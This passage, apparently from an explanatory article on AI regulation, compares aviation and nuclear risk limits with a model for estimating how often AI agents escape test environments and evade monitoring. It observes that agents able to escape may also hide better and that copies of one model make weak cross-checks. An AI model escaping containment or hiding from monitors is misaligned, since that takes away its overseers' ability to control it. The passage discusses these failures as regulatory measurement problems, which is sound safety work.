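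OpenAI has since proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed level of capability, but it leaves open who would enforce this. It wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, so perplexity isn't yet a sound basis for a legal threshold.

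### Risk limits from aviation and nuclear power

A regulator could also set a maximum probability of disaster and require the safety case to show that a system stays below it. For large airliners, certification guidance in Europe and the United States allows a failure that would destroy the aircraft no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per reactor in 10,000 years of operation.

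Nobody establishes such figures by testing alone. By the rule of three, manufacturers would have to fly for three billion hours without a disaster. Instead, they measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 flight hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

0.001³ = one in a billion

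But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three systems together, the chance is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Three copies of the same AI model are likely to share most of their errors, so using them to check each other would add little protection. Even in aviation, engineers don't normally calculate a failure rate for software. They follow development and checking procedures that are stricter when the possible consequences are worse.

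For an AI developer, a similar calculation might estimate how often an agent escapes from its test environment and does harm:

escapes per year = N · p · q

Here N is the number of attempts per year, p is the probability that an attempt gets through the barriers, and q is the probability that monitoring then fails to stop the agent in time. With 1,000 attempts a year and p and q both at 1%, the developer should expect one harmful escape every ten years. To match the nuclear benchmark of once in 10,000 years, the developer would have to reduce p · q by a factor of 1,000.

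To apply such a limit, a regulator would first have to define what counts as an attempt and as a harmful escape. It would then need complete, tamper-proof records to estimate N. Security tests could provide p, and OpenAI says it already has its strongest models try to break out of its systems. The developer could estimate q by staging violations and counting how many its monitors miss.

It would have to measure q, the share of agents that monitoring misses, on agents that had got through the barriers, because an agent clever enough to escape may also be better at hiding. If monitoring misses half of those agents instead of 1%, the estimate rises from one escape every ten years to five a year.

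The figures can also change abruptly between models. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A value of p measured on Sol would have been useless for Astra, so a developer would have to remeasure p for each new model before relying on the old limit.
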